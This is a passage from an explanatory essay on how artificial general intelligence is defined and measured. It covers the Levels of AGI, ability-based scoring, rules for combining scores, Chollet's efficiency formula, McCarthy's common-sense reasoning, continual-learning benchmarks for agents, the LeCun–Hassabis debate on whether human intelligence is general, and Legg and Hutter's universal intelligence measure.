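Morris and colleagues avoid a single pass mark. Their grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and rows for levels of performance. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. (The fourth of these levels was originally "Virtuoso", and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* still has the old name.)

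A general system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical abilities would make it more general but aren't required. The chatbots of September 2023 qualified only as "Emerging" because they reached "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI, and that OpenAI's charter better fits "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher.

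The "Competent" level is demanding because it compares machines with skilled adults. If one adult in a hundred can translate Hungarian, a machine that matches the median translator is better at it than 99.5 per cent of all adults. A Competent AGI would need to match the median skilled adult in most fields, from tax law to chemistry, which no person does.

Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and they hesitate to fix the percentage of tasks that a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100, because individual people also have uneven abilities and we still call them generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that no formal procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also builds systems that would be graded on those levels.

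A later Google DeepMind framework, by Burnell and colleagues, compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, instead of with adults skilled at the task. On a rare skill such as translating Hungarian, this change alone could move a machine from the 50th percentile to the 99th.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores above the median on all ten of the mental faculties they test can match at least half the people in the sample. This probably understates the system's ability, because far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. The true share is higher because people who do well at one mental ability tend to do well at others, but such a system would still have fewer weaknesses than most of the people in its comparison group.

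### A score for each ability

A list of abilities is much shorter than a list of tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Ten abilities might cover thousands of tasks, but it is less clear which tasks a tester should set.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of test results by grouping tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

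GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, with zeros for reasoning about new problems, storing long-term memories, vision and hearing. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning, but only 3 for speed and still 0 for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed these two results in August 2026, when GPT-5 was a year old.

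The "well-educated adult" described by Hendrycks and colleagues is an unusual person. The sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and *contrapposto* in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 per cent represents someone "highly proficient" in every area, not just a person with a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short of the standard for AGI. But the standard is still one person, and they explicitly reject comparing AI with everyone's combined knowledge and skills.

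They leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Adaptability gets only 1 point out of 100, for working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in a card-sorting test where the examiner says just "right" or "wrong". The imaginary office system, which does every clerical task well but cannot learn a new one, would lose that point and the 10 for long-term memory storage, but could still score 89 per cent if it did everything else perfectly.

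| Definition | Which human? | Which tasks? | With a body? | How are results combined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | All workers together | Paid jobs | Yes, for manual jobs | Fraction of jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | Economically valuable work | Not stated | "Most" of the work |
| Coffee test | An ordinary adult | One household task | Yes | Pass or fail |
| Robot college student test | A graduate | A degree course | Yes | The university's rules |
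| Levels of AGI | Adults with the skill, at a chosen percentile | Wide range of non-physical tasks | No | Level reached on most tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Tests of ten mental abilities | No | Sum of ten scores, with 100% for AGI |

### Combining the scores

Even if everyone agreed on the human and the tasks, whether a machine counts as human-level could still depend on the last column. Suppose we test ten abilities and set the human median at 100 on each. A machine scores 300 on six of them and 40 on the other four. Its mean score is 196, almost twice the human figure, and it beats the median on 60 per cent of the abilities, but it scores only 40 on its weakest ones.

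Some other rules fall in between. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and the harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. Both penalise low scores more heavily than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean does. We could also cap every score at 100, so that scores above 100 can't make up for low ones.

| Rule | Result | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|
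| Arithmetic mean | 196 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 134 | Yes |
| Share of abilities above the median | 60% | Yes, if more than half is enough |
| Harmonic mean | 83 | No |
| Mean with scores capped at 100 | 76 | No |
| Weakest ability | 40 | No |

The arithmetic mean is the easiest of these to satisfy. If the machine scored zero on its four weak abilities, the mean would still be 180. The mean also depends on the units. A score of 300 makes sense for reading speed, where it means reading three times as many words a minute as the median, but it is hard to say what three times the median in reasoning would be. Counting the abilities above the median, or checking whether the weakest one is above it, gives the same result in any units.

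Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, compared several rules for combining GPT-5's scores. The arithmetic mean was 58 (a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give), the geometric mean 16 and the harmonic mean 0. The 16 is rather arbitrary. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth, and choosing one billionth would have halved the result to 8. Still, the rules respond very differently to improvement in a weak area. Fourati imagines a successor that raises its long-term memory score from 0 to 30. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61, while its geometric mean would jump to about 55.

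Fourati objects that averaging lets strengths hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same warning and recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system that scored 90 per cent overall with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Averaging can make a machine with a serious weakness look close to AGI, but it can't help the machine qualify under their definition. Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so a system reaches 100 per cent only with full marks on all ten.

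*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the minimum rule at every stage. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family.

The minimum rule suits work that needs several abilities at once, since excellent reasoning doesn't help an assistant who has forgotten the instructions. But applied strictly to people, it would absurdly place a blind mathematician below human level because of a zero for vision. Any sensible version has to allow some gaps, which brings back the question of how many.

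It also has a consequence that the phrase "human-level" conceals. For the machine in the example to qualify, its four weak abilities must rise from 40 to 100. If its developers improve only those, it will still be at 300 on the other six when it becomes "human-level". If they improve everything in proportion, the six will reach 750. AI Impacts made the general point in 2014, suggesting that the first human-level AI might be so far ahead of people in many areas that "superhuman" would describe it better. (This assumes that fixing the weaknesses doesn't damage the strengths.)

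Under the arithmetic mean, the same machine would have qualified much earlier if its scores all rose in proportion, when it scored about 153 on six abilities and 20 on the other four. Those scores would have to rise almost fivefold to satisfy the minimum rule. Two companies could therefore announce human-level AI at these two points with machines that differ greatly in ability.

### Preparing for the list

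The main objection to all these definitions is that developers can prepare for a fixed list, which is also Chollet's complaint about benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the test, and they recommend rephrasing the questions to detect this.

The usual reply is that a system can't be specially prepared for a long and varied enough list of tasks. Morris and colleagues consider it infeasible to optimise a system in advance for every possible use, so they think a general system must be able to learn. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. A system that passes most of it, including the additions, might still fail at some tasks, but they expect those failures to be too specialised to matter in practice.

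The reply would be weak if the length of Nilsson's list were the only protection against preparing a system for each job separately. If preparing a system for one job took ten engineers a year, preparing for all 1,500 jobs on the list would take 15,000 engineer-years, which a very large technology company could afford.

Variety within each task is a better defence. A receptionist has to deal with lost visitors, angry ones, and occasionally one with an unusual problem, and no training set covers every case. Adams and colleagues want tests with this kind of openness, where the machine cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events and must take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep their questions private and have an independent party check the results. Keeping the questions private prevents a system from seeing the answers in advance, though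 developers who know the type of question can still train the system on similar ones.

The reply is fairly convincing if there are enough open-ended tasks, because success is then much more likely to come from learning than from preparation, especially on tasks that testers added after the developers had finished. But the score doesn't measure how much help the system needed. Two systems could pass the tests for all 1,500 jobs, one after an hour's instruction in each job and the other after a year of engineering on each. Nilsson's fraction would be the same for both, whereas Chollet wanted a measure that would distinguish them.

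## What adapting as well as a human would require

A receptionist who meets an unusual visitor has to work out which facts matter before she can use them. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy described this ability as the main difference between people and the programs of his day.

John McCarthy distinguished two situations a thinker can be in. In a "bounded informatic situation", someone has already decided what to take into account. For example, astronomers often calculate a comet's path from gravity alone and ignore the gas escaping from it. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. In the "common sense informatic situation", which is where people usually are, the known facts are incomplete and nobody can say in advance which other facts might be relevant.

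Adding probabilities doesn't turn a bounded situation into a common sense one. A program that uses wet pavement to estimate the chance that it has rained will never account for a burst water main if its programmers left that off the list of causes.

### Measuring a building with a barometer

McCarthy illustrated the difference with an exam question asking how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The expected answer is to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom and multiply the difference between the readings by the ratio of the density of mercury to that of air. Mercury is about 11,000 times as dense as air, so a difference of 4 millimetres on the barometer means the building is about 44 metres tall.

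But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall. A fall of three seconds gives 44 metres too. Or the student could compare the barometer's shadow with the building's, lower the barometer on a string and measure the string, or ignore the barometer and count the storeys. The student could even offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height.

To grade the answer about the falling barometer, a machine would need Galileo's law, but also the information that buildings have roofs and what shape they are. To grade the answer about the janitor, it would need no physics, only information about what janitors know and what they might accept as a bribe. Nobody could give the machine a complete list of the relevant facts, because the next student may give an answer that depends on different ones.

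Most students give the expected answer because they infer from the physics exam setting that the barometer is there to measure air pressure. McCarthy thought people constantly simplify problems by assuming that only what seems relevant is relevant. This assumption has to be provisional, since a new fact can overturn a conclusion based on it. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, unlike ordinary logic, in which extra premises never remove a conclusion. An adaptable machine would therefore still work on bounded problems, but it would choose the boundaries itself and change them when it learned something new.

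### Taking in a new fact without starting over

Suppose the student with the falling barometer learns that his stopwatch may be off by half a second. If the fall really took three and a half seconds, the building is 60 metres tall, so he might prefer to use the string. He can change his plan without rethinking everything he knows about buildings. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) used the title phrase for the ability to accept changes to one's picture of a subject without starting again.

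His test case was an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Most textbooks follow the computer scientist Saul Amarel and describe each position with three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, so a beginner can write a program to search them.

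Someone might add to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that there is one oar on each bank, and that one person can row with a single oar but two people need both. A human reader understands this at once. A program written for the original puzzle has no way to represent an oar, so a programmer has to rebuild it. It would also need rebuilding if three missionaries could convert a lone cannibal, or if one of the missionaries were Jesus, who can walk across. McCarthy used the phrase "education by brain surgery" for having to rewrite a formula inside a program to teach it something new.

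He wanted a logical language in which adding a sentence would be enough to change the puzzle, but admitted that he didn't know how to write one that would handle most of his variants. Language models avoid part of this difficulty because they accept the puzzle in English, so a user can add the oars by typing a sentence. The models still have to change the conclusions that depend on the oars and keep the others the same.

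### Chollet's formula

McCarthy described the situations that a human-level machine would have to handle, but he gave no way to compare two machines that both handle them. Chollet's 2019 paper offers one. Since developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, he proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it is given into new skill. In simplified form, his formula is:

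*I* = the average, over all the tasks, of *W* × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)

- *I* is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks.
- *W* is the value we place on reaching a chosen level of skill at a task.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't give away. It is zero if the test merely repeats the examples.
- *P* is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system has before it starts.
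- *E* is experience, the relevant information it receives while learning, also as a share of the solution. If the system fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts twice.

(The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could lead to the skill.)

Suppose systems A and B learn to process a new tax form with 95 per cent accuracy. We set *W* at 1. The training course leaves 60 per cent of the solution for the learner to work out, so *GD* is 0.6. Both systems start with 0.2 of the solution, and each run through the course supplies another 0.4. A needs one run and B needs seven. System C learns the same form with hardly any instruction, because its engineers had seen a draft and built in most of the answer.

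| System | *GD* | *P* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.6 |

All three would get the same mark on a test of skill, but A scores five times as high as B on Chollet's measure. C also scores below A, even though it received only a quarter as much instruction, because most of its success came from the engineers. Judged by instruction time alone, C would be the quickest learner of the three.

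Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's formula exactly for a real system, because he defines them by the length of the shortest program that would do the job, and no general method can find that length. The formula is more useful as advice on designing tests, which is to choose tasks that nobody could have prepared for and to control what the test-takers already know. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs tests based on his ideas, also bases its definition of AGI on the formula, calling it "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

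*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the word. A more practical problem for adaptability is that the formula leaves out retention. It measures only how a system reaches a skill, so a machine that forgot the tax form overnight could score as well as one that remembered it for years.

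### What people bring to a new task

People often need very little experience to learn something new. Shown one example of an unfamiliar handwritten letter, they can recognise other people's versions of it, break it into strokes, and invent new letters in the same style. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues tried to explain this by listing the ingredients of human learning that the neural networks of the time lacked.

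Some of the knowledge that helps people adapt is present in infancy. By two months, babies expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another, which Lake and colleagues call intuitive physics. Babies also expect other people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently, which is intuitive psychology. Both greatly reduce the practice people need later. For example, someone who sees an expert video game player steer around the birds concludes that birds are dangerous, without losing a life to one.

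The remaining ingredients are about how people learn. As well as picking up patterns, people form causal models, which are ideas of what makes things happen. They build new concepts from familiar parts (compositionality). They also learn to learn, so each task makes related ones easier.

A causal model lets a person answer many different questions about the same scene. After training on at least 100,000 scenes, PhysNet, a neural network built by Facebook researchers, matched people at judging from photographs whether a small tower of blocks would fall, but it could answer only that question. A person can also say what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together or made the bottom one out of ice. Likewise, people who know a game can play it for the lowest possible score or try to beat a friend by just a little. Lake and colleagues observed that a game-playing network of the time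 would have needed retraining for each of these goals.

One reviewer objected that such comparisons are unfair, because people come to a new game after years of related experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people learn so fast because they never start from scratch. Chollet would count those years as prior knowledge, which lowers a learner's score. The two positions are compatible, since Lake and colleagues explain why people learn quickly and Chollet describes how to compare learners fairly. But both make language models awkward to assess, because these models are trained on far more text than any person has read, and it is hard to know how much of a "new" task their training already covered.

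The ingredients are a theory of how people adapt, but a machine that adapted just as well by other means would still be adaptable. So it is safer to state the requirements as abilities a system must have. The accounts above suggest six, which the imaginary office system from earlier can illustrate.

| Requirement | An office system that fails it |
|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Needs hundreds of corrected invoices to learn a layout that a clerk learns from two |
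| Transfer | Can settle complaints about deliveries but has to start again with complaints about repairs |
| Retention | Learns a new tax rule and loses the old filing rules |
| Deciding what is relevant | Applies a rule for foreign invoices to every invoice |
| Finding the goal when none is stated | Waits for instructions while the waiting room fills up |
| Noticing failure | Sends the same form again each time the tax office rejects it |

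### Few examples and transfer

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights normally stay fixed after the model's release, but the model can still adapt to whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well AI agents improve with experience, dates the broad demonstration of this ability to 2020, when a large model learned many tasks from a few examples in its context. So the gap that Lake and colleagues described has narrowed a great deal for simple tasks.

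Learning a job from one's own attempts is harder. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or answering requests with one set of apps. They scored each task before the model had learned anything from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. When the model kept nothing from earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. When it could see a selection of its earlier attempts in its context window, it succeeded up to 49.4 per cent of the time and used fewer steps looking things up. The model did transfer what it had learned, but only between similar tasks, and it made sixteen attempts at a time, which is more practice than most clerks get.

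A stronger model can do well on later tasks without having learned anything from earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each system twice, with and without its memory of earlier problems, and divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4 per cent. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which date from early 2026. The theoretical maximum may also be out of reach for people.

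Neither experiment shows exactly what a system carries over. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, suggest testing this by changing a puzzle's colours and positions while keeping its rule, then changing the rule while keeping the appearance. A system that has learned the rule should still solve the puzzle after the first change and give different answers after the second.

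### Retention

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested retention by training a small model on using software tools, then on finance, then on biology. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's standing instructions without changing its weights. Accuracy on finance improved by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. Another method changed the weights while keeping the model's answers close to its earlier ones. The model trained this way finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

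Methods of this second kind were stable but slow to replace outdated facts, as the same study found using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning handled these changes best, although errors in the reward easily disrupted it. A system that never forgot anything would keep giving last year's tax rate, so a system also has to discard facts that are no longer true.

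Experiments also tend to make retention easier than it is in real life. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which includes keeping old competence among its criteria for adaptive systems, researchers usually tell the learner where one task ends and the next begins, but in most real settings nobody does. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the learner gets no task labels, learns the whole time, and is never reset, so its mistakes are not erased. People at work meet this standard every day. The agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested did not have to, because every attempt began in a fresh copy of the environment, without the effects of earlier mistakes.

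### Deciding what is relevant

One of the tests by Asawa and colleagues comes close to the common sense situation. An agent has to answer forty questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, and it does better the fewer queries it needs. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, someone renames the tables and reformats some columns, so the agent has to work out which of the facts it has learned still hold. The tested systems often kept relying on wrong conclusions formed early on, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

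*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares updating facts to McCarthy's "frame problem" of how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Similarly, a model that learns of a change in the world has to work out which of its other beliefs are still true.

An AI system can also bring saved lessons into tasks where they don't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that writes itself a rule for one kind of bug and stores it in a shared memory. The rule may later be added to the agent's instructions for fixing a different kind of bug.

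Mirtaheri and colleagues found a subtler mistake in agents that could see their past attempts. These agents stopped rereading the documentation for the apps, which was sensible because the apps still worked the same way. But on the database tasks, they increasingly submitted answers without running a single query to test them. They treated checking a new answer as if it were as unnecessary as rereading the documentation. When the experimenters added reinforcement learning, the agents went back to querying the database but still avoided needless lookups elsewhere. So training can teach at least a small model to distinguish, to some extent, between information it can reuse and answers it still has to check.

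### Finding the goal

There is little evidence on this requirement because nearly all these experiments supply both the goal and a grader. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts learning agents into five tiers and places current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex in the lowest, with signs of the next tier up. Agents in both tiers are given their goals, and only those in the top tier choose their own research problems. Discovering an existing goal, as a person does in an unfamiliar game without instructions, is different from choosing one. ARC-AGI-3, covered in a later section, puts machines in that situation.

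A machine's ability to find a goal is hard to test fairly. The test has to include clues that a person could use, and one database task in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment accidentally lacked them. The agent had to list loans in two groups, with a count for each. Four versions of the agent made sixteen attempts each, and all 64 failed. In the attempts the researchers describe in detail, the grader rejected the answer because the larger group was not in the first row. The task had never mentioned this requirement, so most people would have failed too.

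### Noticing failure

McCarthy thought that human-level AI would need some ability to observe its own thinking, at least to judge whether it was using its time well. Current tests require less of this ability, since they usually notify the agent when it has failed.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 tasks from professional jobs. Each task has five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one version of the test, an agent that fails gets a diagnosis of what went wrong and a second try. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the diagnosis and second try together raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The diagnosis may account for less than that, because a second try would help a little even without one. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in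 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

An agent can succeed on a second try without understanding its first mistake. Kim and Kim distinguish an agent that changes the faulty part of its plan from one that keeps producing new answers until one works. Both may reach the right answer, and the second method is legitimate if attempts take little effort. A tester can tell them apart by supplying evidence against one part of the plan and checking whether only that part changes.

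Without a grader, an agent has to look for its own errors. In one of Mirtaheri and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to read an electricity bill and ask each roommate for an equal share. One agent working from past attempts read the bill for $119, found three roommates, asked each for $31.25 and finished. The correct share, counting the person who paid, was $29.75. Such agents checked their results in about 6 per cent of attempts at this task and succeeded in 10 out of 16. With reinforcement learning added, they checked in about 44 per cent and succeeded every time. This is one task in one run, but the added training also led to more checking across all the app tasks.

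### Does adapting in context count as learning?

Anything a model works out in its context window is lost when the session ends, unless someone saves it. The harness, the software around the model that manages its input and memory, can store notes or old transcripts and put them back into the window next time. The other way to keep a lesson is to train the model on it, which changes its weights. Researchers disagree about whether the model itself has learned anything if its weights never change.

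Some researchers hold that a system can learn without changing its weights, because they judge learning by what the system can do afterwards. *Continual Learning Exam* defines learning as a change, brought about by experience, in the weights or in what the harness (the software around the model) keeps. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats the idea that abilities reside only in weights as an outdated assumption of earlier research. *Learning on the Job* (2026) supports this view with results from an agent that had fixed weights and an external memory. The agent used corrections from its work to solve 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed.

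One argument against relying on notebooks is that they leave out part of a skill. A medical student with perfect notes on a thousand operations is still not a surgeon. McCarthy remarked that even a mathematician or a stockbroker, who works entirely with symbols, can't put all of his skill into words. A result from Asawa and colleagues is consistent with this. Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 per cent with its full history and 18.2 per cent with a notepad that it kept itself, so the notes seem to have lost something useful.

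However, a full history eventually fills the context window. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, the best way to manage the context was to keep successful attempts until the window was full and then add nothing more. A system that does this stops learning at that point. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods are not enough for most kinds of change, which require "actual learning", meaning changes to the weights.

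Changing the weights is not reliably better than using context alone at present. When Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two, reinforcement learning alone raised success from 28.8 to 37.0 per cent, while context alone reached 49.4 per cent. Another method of training the weights lowered success to 27.1 per cent. Combining context with reinforcement learning did best, at 51.6 per cent. On the longest series, 44 database tasks, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as context alone. Weights may matter more as experience accumulates, or the result may be peculiar to databases.

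The two sides are partly answering different questions. Adapting in context clearly counts as learning under Chollet's formula, because the system gains a skill it did not have before. It meets the retention requirement only if the system still has the skill later. A fair comparison with a person would therefore test the whole system, including its harness, after a delay and much unrelated work, and would let the person take notes too.

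The office system described earlier needed engineers to update it whenever the tax rules changed. A current model could read the new rules and apply them the same day, so it is already more adaptable in that respect. It is much harder to say whether it would still apply them correctly after a year and ten thousand documents, and series of 21 to 44 tasks are too short to show this.

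## Whether human intelligence is general

Shanahan's description of AGI and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both measure a machine's generality against people, which makes sense only if people are general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks they are not. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the full case for LeCun's view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026).

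### The case that people are specialists

In outline, the argument is:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. People do well, or can learn to do well, only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.
3. Human intelligence is therefore specialised and not general.
4. A machine that could do everything people do would therefore not be general either.
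5. A machine doesn't have to be general to be useful, and with limited resources a specialist usually does better.
6. AI researchers should therefore aim for machines that adapt quickly to tasks that matter.

To support the first premise, Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Walking feels easy because our ancestors' survival depended on it. The paradox is good evidence that we misjudge what is difficult, but it isn't evidence of how much people can learn.

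The second premise rests mainly on chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write. LeCun said on the podcast that people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking just two moves ahead for each side means considering about 810,000 sequences.

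Carlsen's defeats by computers show that his performance is limited, but the argument is about generality. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that the two are connected, because how general a system looks depends on the level of performance we require. If we require the level of the best chess program, no human counts as able to play chess. But if we required the level of the best specialised machine at every task, hardly anything would count as general, and we couldn't use the word to compare people with pocket calculators.

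They do accept that people have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range that evolution prepared them for, so the disagreement is about how wide that range is.

### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer that can run any program. Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis.

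Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This doesn't contradict Hassabis, who was describing what a brain could do without those limits.

Hassabis's standard also seems too easy to meet. Weizenbaum's computer made of toilet paper and stones can run any program, given enough paper, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Hassabis wrote of learning anything computable, which is a stronger claim than running it, but a machine that can run every program may still need someone else to write them. His more persuasive point is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

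### A measure that leaves people out

Universal intelligence has a precise definition, which doesn't mention people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted to be able to compare a person, a fly and a robot on one scale. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. Chess is one environment, and guessing coin tosses for money is another. Their formula is:

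Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in *E*, of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
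- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose the coin game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 1,000. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the coin game adds 1/2 × 1/1,024 to its score, or about 0.0005. A perfect chess player adds 2^(−1,000), which has about 300 zeros after the decimal point. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, which could only play chess, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

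*V* counts rewards from the first move, before the agent knows what kind of environment it is in, so agents that learn slowly score lower. Goldfeder and colleagues overlook this when they criticise the measure for emphasising ability over adaptability.

Legg and Hutter said it was hard to know how people would score without experiments. They considered the human brain "quite specialised", because much of it processes information from our particular sense organs, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had come close to LeCun's view 18 years before his colleague Hassabis attacked it.

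Nobody can calculate Υ or Chollet's formula exactly, because both require ruling out every shorter program. That is impossible because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter proposed testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also counts running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which they acknowledged was not straightforward.

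The formula also depends on a choice about which environments matter more. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58 as the next number. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor. The razor is a sensible bet if the world is mostly simple, but an agent will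 get little credit for excelling in complicated environments.

The choice of reference machine can matter even more, because the length of a program depends on the language we write it in. We could design a language in which the shortest program describes a world that gives full reward to any agent that begins by doing nothing and no reward to any other. If that world had 99.9 per cent of the weight, an agent that never acted would score at least 0.999.

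Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable way of behaving, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They called the measure "entirely subjective". They considered the machines in their proofs unnatural, but found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition of intelligence that leaves people out therefore still requires a decision about which tasks count.

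### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that truly general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert and Macready proved one of these theorems, for programs that search for the best solution to a problem, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). If a program does better than average on one class of problems, it must do worse than average on others, so no program is best over all possible problems.

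A small example illustrates a similar theorem about learning. Suppose a program is given the correct labels, "cat" or "not cat", for two photographs and has to guess the label of a third. If every possible labelling of the three is equally likely, the third photograph is "cat" half the time, whatever the first two labels were, so no program can do better on average than a coin flip. The same holds for any number of photographs.

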